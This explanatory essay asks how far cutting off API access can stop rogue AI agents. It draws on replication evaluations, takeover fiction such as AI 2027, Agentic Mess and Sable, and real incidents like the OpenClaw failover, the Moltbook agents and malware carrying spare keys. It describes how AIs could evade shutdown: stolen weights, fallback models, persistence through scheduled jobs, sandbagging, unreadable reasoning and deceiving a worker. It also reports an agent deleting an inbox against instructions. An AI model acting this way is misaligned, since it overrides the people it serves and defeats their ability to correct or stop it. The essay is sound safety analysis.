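# Cutting off API access as a way to stop rogue AI agents, in takeover stories and in practice

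## How a language-model agent depends on the company that serves its model

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what to do next. People use agents to write software, search the web and handle correspondence, sometimes for hours with little supervision. The program usually runs on the user's computer or a rented server. The model usually runs on machines controlled by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the program reaches it over the internet.

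That arrangement bears on the long-standing worry that an AI agent might go rogue, meaning that it acts outside the control of its developer and operator, towards ends they did not intend. If a rogue agent has to send every decision to a company's servers, the company could stop it by refusing its requests. In AI takeover stories written since 2023, the AI has needed some way round this, and incidents in 2025 and 2026 have made it a practical matter too. How much the company can achieve by refusing depends on where the different parts of the agent are.

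### One cycle of an agent

Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to produce output is called inference. Companies that sell access to their best models rarely share the file. They keep it on their own machines, and customers' software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) and receives only outputs. This arrangement is called central serving, and the company that runs the model is the provider. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account.

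The scaffold around the model is ordinary software that sends the model prompts, carries out the actions it chooses and stores its notes. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes in detail the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in a version that runs on the user's computer. If the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project, the cycle runs as follows.

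1. The scaffold assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may call, a note of the folder it is working in, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the provider.
2. The provider's servers convert the text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), run the model on them and return the output. In Bolin's example the output is a request to run a command that prints the README.
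3. The scaffold runs the command on the user's machine.
4. It appends the model's request and the text of the README to the history, and sends the whole history back to the provider for the next action.

The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of an action. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for software developers, describes the same loop and states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a request in a fixed format, and other software, usually the customer's, has to execute it. For a few tools, including web search and a closed environment for running code, Anthropic executes the action on its own servers, and a single request to the model may trigger several searches before a reply comes back. An agent that relies on those tools depends on the provider for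 some of its actions as well as for its model.

The code, the credentials and most of the memory stay on the user's side. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, part of the manual for Codex, lists the contents of one local folder: a settings file, login credentials (unless the operating system's keychain stores them), a record of past sessions if the user keeps one, and logs. OpenAI publishes the scaffold's code. Codex sends the full history with every request, so the server can answer without having kept the earlier ones. Bolin calls such requests "stateless".

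An agent that uses OpenAI's models may keep some of its memory on the user's machine in encrypted form, which OpenAI's servers decrypt. The servers return part of the model's reasoning this way. When the agent's history approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, they also return a shortened version that includes an encrypted item. An agent that lost its OpenAI account would presumably still have these encrypted items but could no longer use them.

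Only the provider has the model's weights. When the provider refuses a request, the scaffold receives an error instead of an action. Its code still works, its files are intact, and any command it has already started will continue, but no software on the machine can choose a new action. The scaffold can repeat the request or follow any fallback that a programmer wrote into it beforehand. Revocation, the provider's refusal to continue answering requests, can apply to one key, one account, a group of users or everyone.

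Revoking API access stops an agent permanently only if its scaffold has no other route to a model, meaning no other way to get model output. Another route could be a second key, a different provider, or a copy of some model's weights. In Codex, for example, the provider is a setting. According to OpenAI, a user can connect the program to Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud service, to the French developer Mistral, or to a model running on the same computer. An agent that switches routes can keep its files and code, though a different model may choose worse actions from the same history.

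### Four hosting arrangements

Who can cut an agent off from its model depends on who holds the model's weights and whose hardware they run on. Weight exfiltration means copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems without permission. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and run.

| Arrangement | Where the weights run | Who can stop the agent |
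|---|---|---|
| A customer's agent calling an API | On the provider's servers | The provider, by revocation; also whoever controls the machine with the scaffold |
| An agent run inside the developer | On the developer's own servers | The developer, which controls both the weights and the scaffold |
| Exfiltrated weights on outside hardware | On rented, borrowed or stolen machines | Whoever controls those machines, or an authority that can compel them; revocation has no effect |
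| An open-weight model on any hardware | On any machine with enough capacity | Whoever controls the machine; the publisher cannot recall the copies |

In the ordinary case, shown in the first row, either the customer or the provider can stop the agent. The customer can shut down the scaffold if they notice the trouble and still control the machine it runs on. The provider may be answering requests from many thousands of scaffolds, and it can refuse them all without finding out where any of them are running. If a cloud company resells access to the model, that company may have to refuse the requests instead.

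An agent that a developer runs for its own research goes through the same cycle, but no customer account stands between it and the model. Because the developer runs both halves of the cycle, it can shut down both, but no outside provider can do so if the developer is slow to act. The agent may also be working on systems much closer to the ones that store the weights.

In the last two rows, the agent no longer depends on the model's original developer. It still needs compute, the processors (mainly GPUs) on which a model runs, so whoever supplies them can still shut it off. A cloud company that found a leading developer's unreleased weights on a rented server would know that something was wrong, but an open-weight model would look like ordinary customer use, at least until the agent did something that drew attention. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company's API. That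 company can refuse requests, as any provider can, but the customer can use the same weights elsewhere.

### The first replication tests

The researchers who first tested whether an agent could keep itself going designed their experiments around an agent that reaches its model through an API. *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI released in March 2023, includes a system card that covers the model's risks and the tests behind it. OpenAI had given early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and "an account with a language model API", could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more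 robust.

The imagined agent started with an API key, and the model stayed on someone else's servers. ARC's tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through the errands site TaskRabbit. (In a famous episode, a TaskRabbit worker solved a CAPTCHA after the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.) Two other tasks bear directly on the agent's dependence on the company. One was to make sensible plans, which included identifying the main vulnerabilities of the agent's situation, and the API account is surely one of them. The other was to set up an open-source language model on a new server, which would be a first step toward using a model that doesn't depend on that account.

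ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild". This finding was preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and did not have the final version, which could take in longer texts and was better at problem-solving. According to the system card, a reliable judgement would require further experiments.

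Later in 2023, ARC Evals published a fuller method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The report named this ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and defined it as an agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to novel challenges it encounters in the wild. On its website, ARC Evals described replication more concretely: an AI "could survive on a cloud server", obtain money and compute, and use them to make more copies of itself.

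The definition does not require that a model be able to exfiltrate its own weights or otherwise escape its developer's control. There are good reasons for this. People can steal a model or publish it, so the agent may never have to break out. An agent with a paid account can also spread without holding any weights, because a new copy needs only the scaffold, a machine and a working key. But the definition therefore covers both copies that all depend on one provider, which can refuse to serve them, and copies that have their own weights, which the provider cannot cut off. Later work has narrowed the test. For example, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) requires the AI system itself to copy itself to the target machine and run there. The same paper quotes a variant from Anthropic that tests, among other things, whether a model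 could survive "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". A model could pass that test and still be easy to stop once its provider decided to act.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, ARC Evals tested four agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on each of 12 tasks. One task was to write a new language-model agent that used the OpenAI API, and OpenAI could have cut off that agent's access. Another was to install GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, on a server rented from Amazon. An agent that succeeded at this would have had a model that no provider could withdraw, though one much weaker than GPT-4.

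The instructions for one of the agents told the model that a "scaffolding" program on a cloud server had sent it the text through the OpenAI API, and that the program and the model together formed an "instance". The scaffold offered two commands, one to run instructions on the server and one to add a step of reasoning to the prompt. An instance therefore depends on two sets of machines, and it ends if the owner of either withdraws access. The scaffold, at least, can run anywhere. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a similar GPT-4 agent whose scaffold ran on a laptop.

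None of the four agents completed either of the two tasks, although one got part of the way with GPT-J. They completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. Models have since become far more capable, and even in 2023 these results were a weak upper bound on what agents could do. The researchers did not correct small slips, so an agent could nearly finish a task and fail over a detail. The released version of GPT-4 also completed three tasks that an earlier version had not, which suggests that fairly cheap extra training could make a big difference.

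OpenAI was still using tasks of this type a year later. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests in which the model was asked to build a proxy that relays requests to the OpenAI API, and to load an open-source model and make it available over the network using a Microsoft Azure account. GPT-4o scored 0% across 100 trials, though it often completed single steps, such as logging into a remote machine. A few attempts passed the automatic grader but failed when people reviewed them. In one of these, GPT-4o had started a web server with the correct interface but no model behind it.

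## How takeover stories get past the off-switch

An agent that reaches its model through an API makes an awkward villain, because a provider that notices trouble can cut off its access. A writer who wants such an agent to take over the world has to give it a model the provider doesn't control or explain why the provider fails to act.

Earlier stories could ignore this, because the AI in them was usually a single program that ran wherever someone copied it. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) was one of the last stories of this type before agents with scaffolds became popular. Its AI is a research model in training at MoogleBook, a fictional company. The model comes to identify with Clippy, an evil AI described in a text from its training data. One night it breaks into an outside computer and copies its weights there, about 50 terabytes. The researcher in charge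 is asleep, and the alarms that should detect the transfer don't go off.

MoogleBook can't stop Clippy by refusing its requests, because Clippy no longer sends it any. But Clippy could still lose everything to a shutdown, since its only working copy is on someone else's cloud machine. It can't tell whether MoogleBook has begun to hunt for it. Staying quiet for years would be its best plan if nobody has noticed it, but fatal if somebody has, so it moves fast. It robs a new cryptocurrency and spends the proceeds on cloud computing at $50 million an hour, a rate at which its several hundred million dollars would last less than a day. Clippy now depends on many companies instead of one, though none of them suspects anything.

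### Turning off the APIs

*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), came out a year later and is set in a world where the providers do cut the agents off. They wrote it at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme for small teams, and published it three months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The story begins with two real scaffolds, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Programmers adapt them into thousands of specialised agents, which pass tasks to one another, sometimes for payment in cryptocurrency. Many of the agents use medium-sized open-weight models, because the programmers don't want to depend on the big companies. These models have a poorer understanding of the world than the big ones and hallucinate more.

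One small group then builds an agent that improves itself by rewriting its own scaffold, including the sequence of prompts it sends and the tools it calls. It can't alter the weights of any model. Its goal is to raise its average score on a set of benchmarks, such as chess and mathematics problems. The developers think most warnings about AI are exaggerated, but they add a routine that prevents the agent from running more than one copy of itself. In a closed environment, with a medium-sized open-weight model, the agent's scores rise slowly. They jump when the developers connect it to the network of other agents and, through that network, to better models.

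A day or so later, one of the developers finds the server full of copies. At first the safety routine had worked, returning an error whenever the agent tried to copy itself. The agent treated the error as a bug and got round it with the help of an outside language model. The developer saves the code and turns off the server, but benchmark results keep arriving because some copies are running on machines she doesn't control.

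The group warns the public and sends the full code to the safety teams at the leading AI companies. It publishes only fragments, so that others can recognise the copies but not launch new ones. Programmers write detectors and clean infected servers, and the companies filter out requests to help an agent improve itself. This works for a short time, but the copies differ slightly, and the ones that the detectors miss multiply. Some agents get past the companies' filters by disguising their requests. Soon services are again overloaded with requests, and people can hardly tell which ones come from the agents.

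In the story by von Wendt and colleagues, the companies can no longer pick out the agents, so they "temporarily" (the story's quotation marks) turn off the APIs to the big models for everyone. Smaller models go offline as well. But some agents start copying whole medium-sized models to other servers as a precaution against a shutdown, and others bribe or threaten the people who operate the machines.

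In the rest of the story, the agents fight one another for computers. Online services break down, then finance and supply chains. The blackouts hurt the strongest agents too, and one of them offers to help people repair the damage. By the end it controls most technical infrastructure and all the large language models, and it claims to want the best possible future for humanity. The story's safety experts suspect it is still trying to raise its benchmark score. The ending is fairly open, but the authors add that they believe the scenario would lead to human extinction.

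The story covers the crucial step, copying the models, in one sentence, and this leaves a gap in the plot. An agent that loses the big models has to fall back on a medium-sized one. Earlier in the story, medium-sized models are error-prone, and the agent's scores jump when it gets access to better ones. The agents should therefore become noticeably less capable when the companies turn off the APIs, but von Wendt and colleagues describe no such setback. They also don't explain when the APIs come back, although the agents later compete for access to the most powerful models. The story might have ended differently if the shutdown had lasted longer.

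Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a related objection in a comment under the story. He expected the big labs always to have the best systems, and he thought the open-source models of the time weren't smart enough to get such a self-improving ecosystem going, though he didn't rule it out. Von Wendt agreed, and replied that the group had chosen this scenario because few people had described it in detail, and to point out that open source could be dangerous too. They didn't think it was the most likely path, and their next story would be more "mainstream". Open models are far more capable now than they were in 2023, so Kokotajlo's point about their weakness is dated. His expectation that the labs would have the best models suggests a different plot, in which someone takes a model from one of them.

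### Stolen weights and other people's machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use that plot in the central story of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As SuperSummary's study guide retells it, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs to work on hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable recognises that it could accomplish more without the company's constraints. It knows that Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further, so it works in a way that will make later versions of itself cooperate with its plan. Galvanic's engineers are pleased with the results, carry out the training and release Sable to corporate customers.

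The released copies first seek independence. Sable steals its own eight-terabyte weight file and obtains 2,000 GPUs through some combination of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. One copy runs on those machines continuously, with nobody monitoring it, and coordinates all the others. It has only 1% of the number of GPUs that Galvanic used for the overnight run, but it would keep running even if Galvanic withdrew Sable from all of its customers.

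In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, a government steals the weights of an AI model. In January 2027 the safety team at OpenBrain, the fictional leading American developer, finds that the company's latest model, Agent-2, might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The tests don't establish whether it would try to. The next month, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights. An older model that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House, but the active part of the theft takes less than two hours.

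OpenBrain can't recall the stolen copy. The American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little serious damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. The stolen model works for its new owners and hasn't gone rogue, but later that year American intelligence agencies start to worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors compare this with Cortés, who escaped from Tenochtitlan, allied with rival city-states and used their armies to destroy the city. A government that sheltered an escaped AI could supply it with computers and would have little reason to agree to an American request to shut it down.

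An author can easily make such a theft succeed, but in reality its success would depend on technical details, such as how fast data can leave the building. According to the notes, OpenBrain responds to the theft by closing many of its fastest outside connections, after which a similar theft would take more than three months. That would seriously hinder Sable's plan too. Experts also disagree about whether a model could do the copying itself. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found models able to copy themselves to other machines, but that some experts doubt this would work outside the group's test environments.

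### An AI that its developer keeps running

An AI doesn't need to escape if its developer trusts it and keeps running it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is in this position. OpenBrain finishes it in September 2027 and runs about 300,000 copies to do research inside the company, at roughly 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. Its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, and its goals have come to differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. As long as OpenBrain trusts it, Agent-4 will be able to design the next model, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's, and trying to escape could ruin that plan.

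OpenBrain does get evidence against Agent-4. The previous model, Agent-3, is in charge of testing it and finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some tasks in alignment research (research on how to make an AI's goals match those its developers intended). This suggests that Agent-4 has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Other tools indicate that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team then asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until people understand what is going on. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

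The worried researchers ask this committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with quick fixes that don't work. Nothing technical prevents OpenBrain from stopping Agent-4, since it has the weights, the scaffold and the hardware. In August it had also agreed with the government to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detected something suspicious.

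In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains influence gradually instead. It makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would lead it to stop the project. It also advises members of Congress and military leaders, who would soon find losing access to it as disabling as working without a laptop. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in the notes that Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed at this point, since people could still stop it permanently or delay it for a long time. The threat of a shutdown gives people some time, but it also gives Agent-5 a strong reason to hide what it is doing. That December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone.

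Sable also benefits from its developer's ignorance. Galvanic had trained its models not to escape and had tested its safeguards on earlier versions. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages in which Sable's thinking changes so much during the overnight run that an alarm "fails to fire". Sable holds back a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, to avoid attracting too much attention. Months later it breaks into Galvanic's systems and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with weights of its own design. Galvanic then releases this model to the public.

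Later in the story, Sable designs a virus that gives people cancer, and every GPU in the world runs Sable-mini, which can work out a treatment for one patient in an hour. Switching Sable off would then also mean giving up the treatments, and patients would die. In SuperSummary's account, nobody tries to shut it down.

AI in Context compiled its list of differences because it had retold the story in a 40-minute video. In the book, Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers, which people can't read. In the video it reasons in words, like current models, because AI in Context wanted to suggest that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to cause such a disaster. The change makes Sable more familiar, but it also makes it harder to explain why the alarm stays silent, since a monitor would have some chance of reading an escape plan written in words.

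Companies may also choose to give up that chance. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a race among several American companies. OpenBrain and a rival called NeuroMorph let their models reason in numbers because this is more efficient. A third company, Elaris Labs, finds that this makes undesired behaviour harder to catch, and keeps its model's reasoning readable to protect its reputation for reliability. Each company's decision also matters less when several are racing, since Elaris could withdraw its own model but not NeuroMorph's.

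### What the authors argue for and what they assume

The table has two rows for *AI 2027*, because the theft of Agent-2 and the decision about Agent-4 raise different problems.

| Scenario | Who runs the model | Does anyone try to cut it off? | Why the AI keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern (Clippy) | MoogleBook at first, then the owners of hacked and rented machines | Not in the first days after the escape, though Clippy fears it | Nobody is watching the training run, and the alarms stay silent |
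| von Wendt and colleagues | Companies with big closed models; anyone with an open-weight model | Yes: a developer turns off her server, and the companies first filter requests and then turn off their APIs | Copies are already running elsewhere, and some agents copy medium-sized models |
| *AI 2027*, stolen Agent-2 | DeepCent, on Chinese hardware | The United States attacks DeepCent's systems | China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks |
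| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 | OpenBrain, in its own data centres | Researchers ask the Oversight Committee to end its use | The committee votes 6–4 to continue |
| SuperSummary (Sable) | Galvanic and its customers; Sable itself on 2,000 GPUs | No | Galvanic doesn't know what it has released |

Clippy and Sable survive because nobody realises in time that anything is wrong. In *AI 2027*, people discover the theft too late, and they find signs of Agent-4's sabotage but can't agree on what those signs mean. In the story by von Wendt and colleagues, people discover the copies early but soon lose the ability to recognise them.

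Some of these plots come with much more support than others. Von Wendt and colleagues are open about what they assume. Their story requires that open-source agents become a major movement, and that no leading company builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) before the agent spreads. It also requires that an agent can become much more capable by rewriting its scaffold, and they call their ideas about how much more "unsupported speculations". They consider the events plausible if the assumptions hold. The agents' ability to copy an open-weight model needs little defence, since anyone can download one. But they give no argument that a medium-sized model would be good enough to keep the takeover going.

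Yudkowsky and Soares offer several ways for Sable to steal its weights and several ways for it to obtain GPUs, without committing to any. In a coda, they explain that the details are illustrations and only the ending is a prediction. They compare the situation to playing the chess program Stockfish, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. This is a reasonable answer to a critic who objects to one particular method of theft, because ruling out one method doesn't help much if there are many.

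The comparison is less convincing at the stage of the story where the off-switch matters most. When Sable steals its weights, it isn't yet smart enough to redesign itself without changing its goals, and it depends on human infrastructure for years afterwards. It becomes overwhelmingly superior only at the end. A company with the only copy of the weights could also shut the AI down, an option the rules of chess don't give a losing player. In Yudkowsky and Soares's plot, Sable prevents this by making sure that Galvanic never sees a reason to do it. But then the prediction depends on Sable being able to hide from people who are looking for exactly this kind of behaviour, while it is still far from all-powerful.

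In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors acknowledge that AIs often break out of their data centres in earlier takeover scenarios. They consider this possible but not the most likely course, because people would probably notice an escape eventually, and this risk would outweigh the benefits to the AI. They also give reasons why they might be wrong. An AI might find it hard to make its successor loyal to it, which would make waiting for the next model less attractive. Copies outside the data centre could act quickly and aggressively without human approval. Discovery might also have only mild consequences, because a company in a race might make only hasty and ineffective changes to the copies it still had.

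That last reason is also a reason for the AI to stay. A company too rushed to respond properly to an escape will probably also be too rushed to respond to warning signs inside its own data centre. The committee's vote is an example.

The argument for staying also requires that the AI can keep its developer's trust. AI 2027 tries not to rely on superhuman persuasion for this, and says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5's task is fairly easy because many of the people it advises already want to believe that it is safe, and they are worried about China. The story's earlier assumption that Agent-4's training would give it goals hostile to the company's is weaker. AI 2027 presents this assumption as a best guess and stresses that it is very uncertain.

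AI 2027 doesn't claim to know how the committee would vote. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario, and it presents the ending in which the committee keeps Agent-4 as the one that seemed most plausible when it was written. The vote in that ending is 6–4, so two members changing their minds would have reversed it. A second ending, written later, branches off at the same decision. In it, OpenBrain trains a replacement called Safer-1, whose reasoning people can monitor accurately, and humans remain in control.

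## What cutting off access stops and what it leaves running

In *AI 2027*, the committee has to decide about one model in one company's data centres. A provider that sells access to the public has more options, from blocking a single API key to blocking everyone. A narrow block spares other customers, but the provider first has to know a good deal about the agent. To justify turning off the whole service, it only needs to know that one of its users is a dangerous agent.

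### From one key to the whole service

| What the provider refuses | What it must know first | Lawful users who lose access |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Which key the agent is using | The key's owner, who may be a victim of theft, and any other software that uses the key |
| One account | That the trouble goes beyond one key | Everyone who works under the account, such as a company's staff |
| One type of use, such as tool calls | How to recognise that use in the requests it receives | Everyone who does the same thing for good reasons |
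| One model version | Which version the agent depends on | Customers whose products use that version |
| The whole service | That the agent is among its users | All customers |

Revoking a key can lock out an owner who has nothing to do with the agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes QUIETVAULT, a malicious program that steals programmers' credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Those tools presumably send their requests under the victim's own account, so revoking access would end the search but also lock out the victim, and the malware would remain on the computer.

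Banning the whole account stops its holder from creating another key. It does little good if the holder has other accounts, so the provider also has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

A provider could refuse tool calls but keep answering ordinary questions. This would immediately stop a standard agent such as Codex, along with every lawful agent that works the same way. It would probably not stop PROMPTSTEAL, a spying program that the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL requests Windows commands from a model as plain text and runs the reply. To block it, the provider would have to judge what the text is for, and lawful system administrators request similar commands.

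Withdrawing one model version makes most sense when only that version is capable enough to be dangerous, but users can often switch to another easily. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code, requested the model by a name ending in "latest", so it would keep working when Google replaced one release with the next. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers without permission to train its own models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It moved because the new model was more useful, but it could presumably have moved as fast if Anthropic had withdrawn the old one.

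Even shutting down a whole service cuts off access to only one company's models. Krebs on Security (2026) reports on an attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices, in at least 55 countries, over five weeks. An investigation by Amazon's cloud division found that the attacker used one service for most of the planning and to write the tools. The attacker used another for help with moving through a particular victim's network. If the main provider had shut down its service, all its customers would have lost access, but the attacker would still have had the other service.

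### After a refused request

The open-source scaffold OpenClaw shows in detail what an agent does when a provider refuses it. The engineer Peter Steinberger developed OpenClaw, which was released in November 2025. It runs continuously on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can manage email, calendars and files. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), it can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, or a model on the owner's own machine.

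OpenClaw's *Model failover*, part of the project's documentation, describes the sequence. If a provider has revoked the key, it goes roughly as follows.

1. OpenClaw sets the key aside for ten minutes and tries any other credentials the owner has stored for the same provider. It doesn't discard the key, because some providers return this kind of error by mistake during an outage.
2. If all the credentials for that provider fail, OpenClaw tries the next model on a list of fallbacks. That model may belong to another company.
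3. The fallback model answers for the current turn only. On the next turn OpenClaw starts again from the model the owner originally selected.
4. If every model on the list fails, OpenClaw reports the failure to the owner.

The owner has to set up the list of fallbacks beforehand, and OpenClaw ignores it if the owner has picked a specific model for the conversation. Many agents will therefore stop when their first key is revoked. Where a list exists, ordinary code switches to the fallback, so the switch doesn't depend on the model detecting the refusal or trying to keep going.

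OpenClaw gives up sooner when a provider refuses a request because of its content. If OpenAI refuses under its cyberattack policy, OpenClaw may try once more with another OpenAI model, Daybreak Blue. If that fails, it reports the refusal without trying the owner's other fallbacks. Most other refusals end the attempt immediately. So a provider might do more to stop a dangerous task by refusing the request than by revoking the key, since OpenClaw can respond to a revoked key by sending the same task to a competitor. This isn't reliable, though, because anyone can change OpenClaw's code.

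Even if the agent loses every route to a model, work it has already started can continue. OpenClaw wakes up on a schedule to look for things to do, which achieves nothing without a model, but a plain script that the agent scheduled last week will still run. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw, lists scheduled jobs and altered startup scripts among the ways attackers who manipulate an agent can keep their access to a machine, even after someone has fixed the vulnerability they used to get in. A rogue agent with the same permissions could leave the same things behind, and without a model they would be ordinary malware that can do only what its code specifies.

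PROMPTFLUX needed Gemini to rewrite its own code, which was meant to hide it from antivirus software. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Copying files doesn't require a language model, so a copy that lost access to Gemini would have stopped rewriting itself but could presumably still have spread. The program couldn't yet compromise a device when Google Threat Intelligence Group found it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

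An agent's files also remain after its access is cut off. An OpenClaw agent keeps notes and instructions in a workspace folder and loads them again in later sessions. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which someone gets malicious text into that folder, where it influences one session after another. If an agent had put such text in its own folder, the text would still be there when the provider restored access, and a replacement model from another company would read it too, so the owner has to clean the machine as well as change the key.

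Stolen credentials are harder to clean up because a model provider can't cancel a login to someone else's database or server. Each organisation that issued credentials has to cancel its own after learning of the theft. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control pages were open to the internet, letting outsiders read every credential those agents used.

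Krebs on Security describes another case, in which attackers planted OpenClaw itself by slipping it into an official update of Cline, a programming assistant. The update gave OpenClaw full access to thousands of systems without anyone there agreeing to install it. A provider could have refused requests from all those copies, but the software would still have been in place, and whoever controlled it could have supplied another key.

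Some harm is done before anyone can react. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched her OpenClaw agent delete her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her model provider could have prevented the agent's next decision by cutting off access, but it couldn't have restored the messages and had no way of knowing that she objected.

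### The agents on Moltbook

Yue had one agent and knew where it was. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, connected many agents running on private machines. Most of these agents ran on OpenClaw. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), an owner adds Moltbook to an agent as an extension, and the agent then fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it. The agent might read the latest posts, comment, or write a new post.

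Moltbook therefore had some control over what the agents did on the site. It could have stopped the posting by changing the instructions or closing the site, but it couldn't have stopped the agents themselves. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the files that configure each agent are on private machines Moltbook can't reach, and that the agents use models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini.

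If most of the agents depended on those three families of models, then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have stopped most of the network without access to anyone's computer. Agents with a fallback at a fourth company, or with a model on their owner's computer, would have carried on. The companies would also have angered paying customers, because refusing requests from OpenClaw would have stopped an agent from answering its owner's email as well as from posting on Moltbook.

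The providers would have had far fewer customers to cut off than Moltbook's figures suggested. The site claimed 1.5 million agents within days, but Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found only about 17,000 people behind them, and that Moltbook couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. Large companies can manage to revoke access for 17,000 people if they can find the right accounts, but the list of owners was in Moltbook's database, so a provider would have had to identify them from its own traffic.

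It is much less clear whether any of these agents would have tried to survive a cut. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* describes an agent that noted that its existence depended on its humans and began to list what it would need to survive alone, including money, decentralised infrastructure and portable memory. Portable memory would help it move to another machine, but it would still need a model there. The newsletter also repeats a story, which it calls an allegation, that an agent locked its owner out of all his accounts until he physically unplugged it. Because pranksters or deliberate prompting may account for some of the posts, as the Center for AI Safety warns, they are poor evidence of what the agents would have done.

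### Getting access back

The way criminals have dealt with revoked keys suggests how long a cut might last. Malware that queries a model has to carry some means of reaching it. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, from the security company SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, calls such malware "brittle" because it may stop working if the provider revokes its key.

One way malware can keep working after a provider revokes its API key is to carry spare keys. The samples of PROMPTSTEAL that SentinelLABS examined contained 284 different keys for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. The keys had leaked in 2023, two years before anyone discovered the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a more flexible design in PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones. Its operators can send it new Gemini keys while it is running, so they don't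 need to infect the phone again when Google revokes the old ones. Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware on Google Play.

Providers can't revoke every key that turns up inside a program. Keys for the big providers have recognisable formats, so SentinelLABS was able to search for them in a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious software for scanning. It found more than 6,000 keys in over 7,000 files, and almost all of the files were harmless. Most of the owners had apparently left their keys there through carelessness, and revoking every key would have broken their software.

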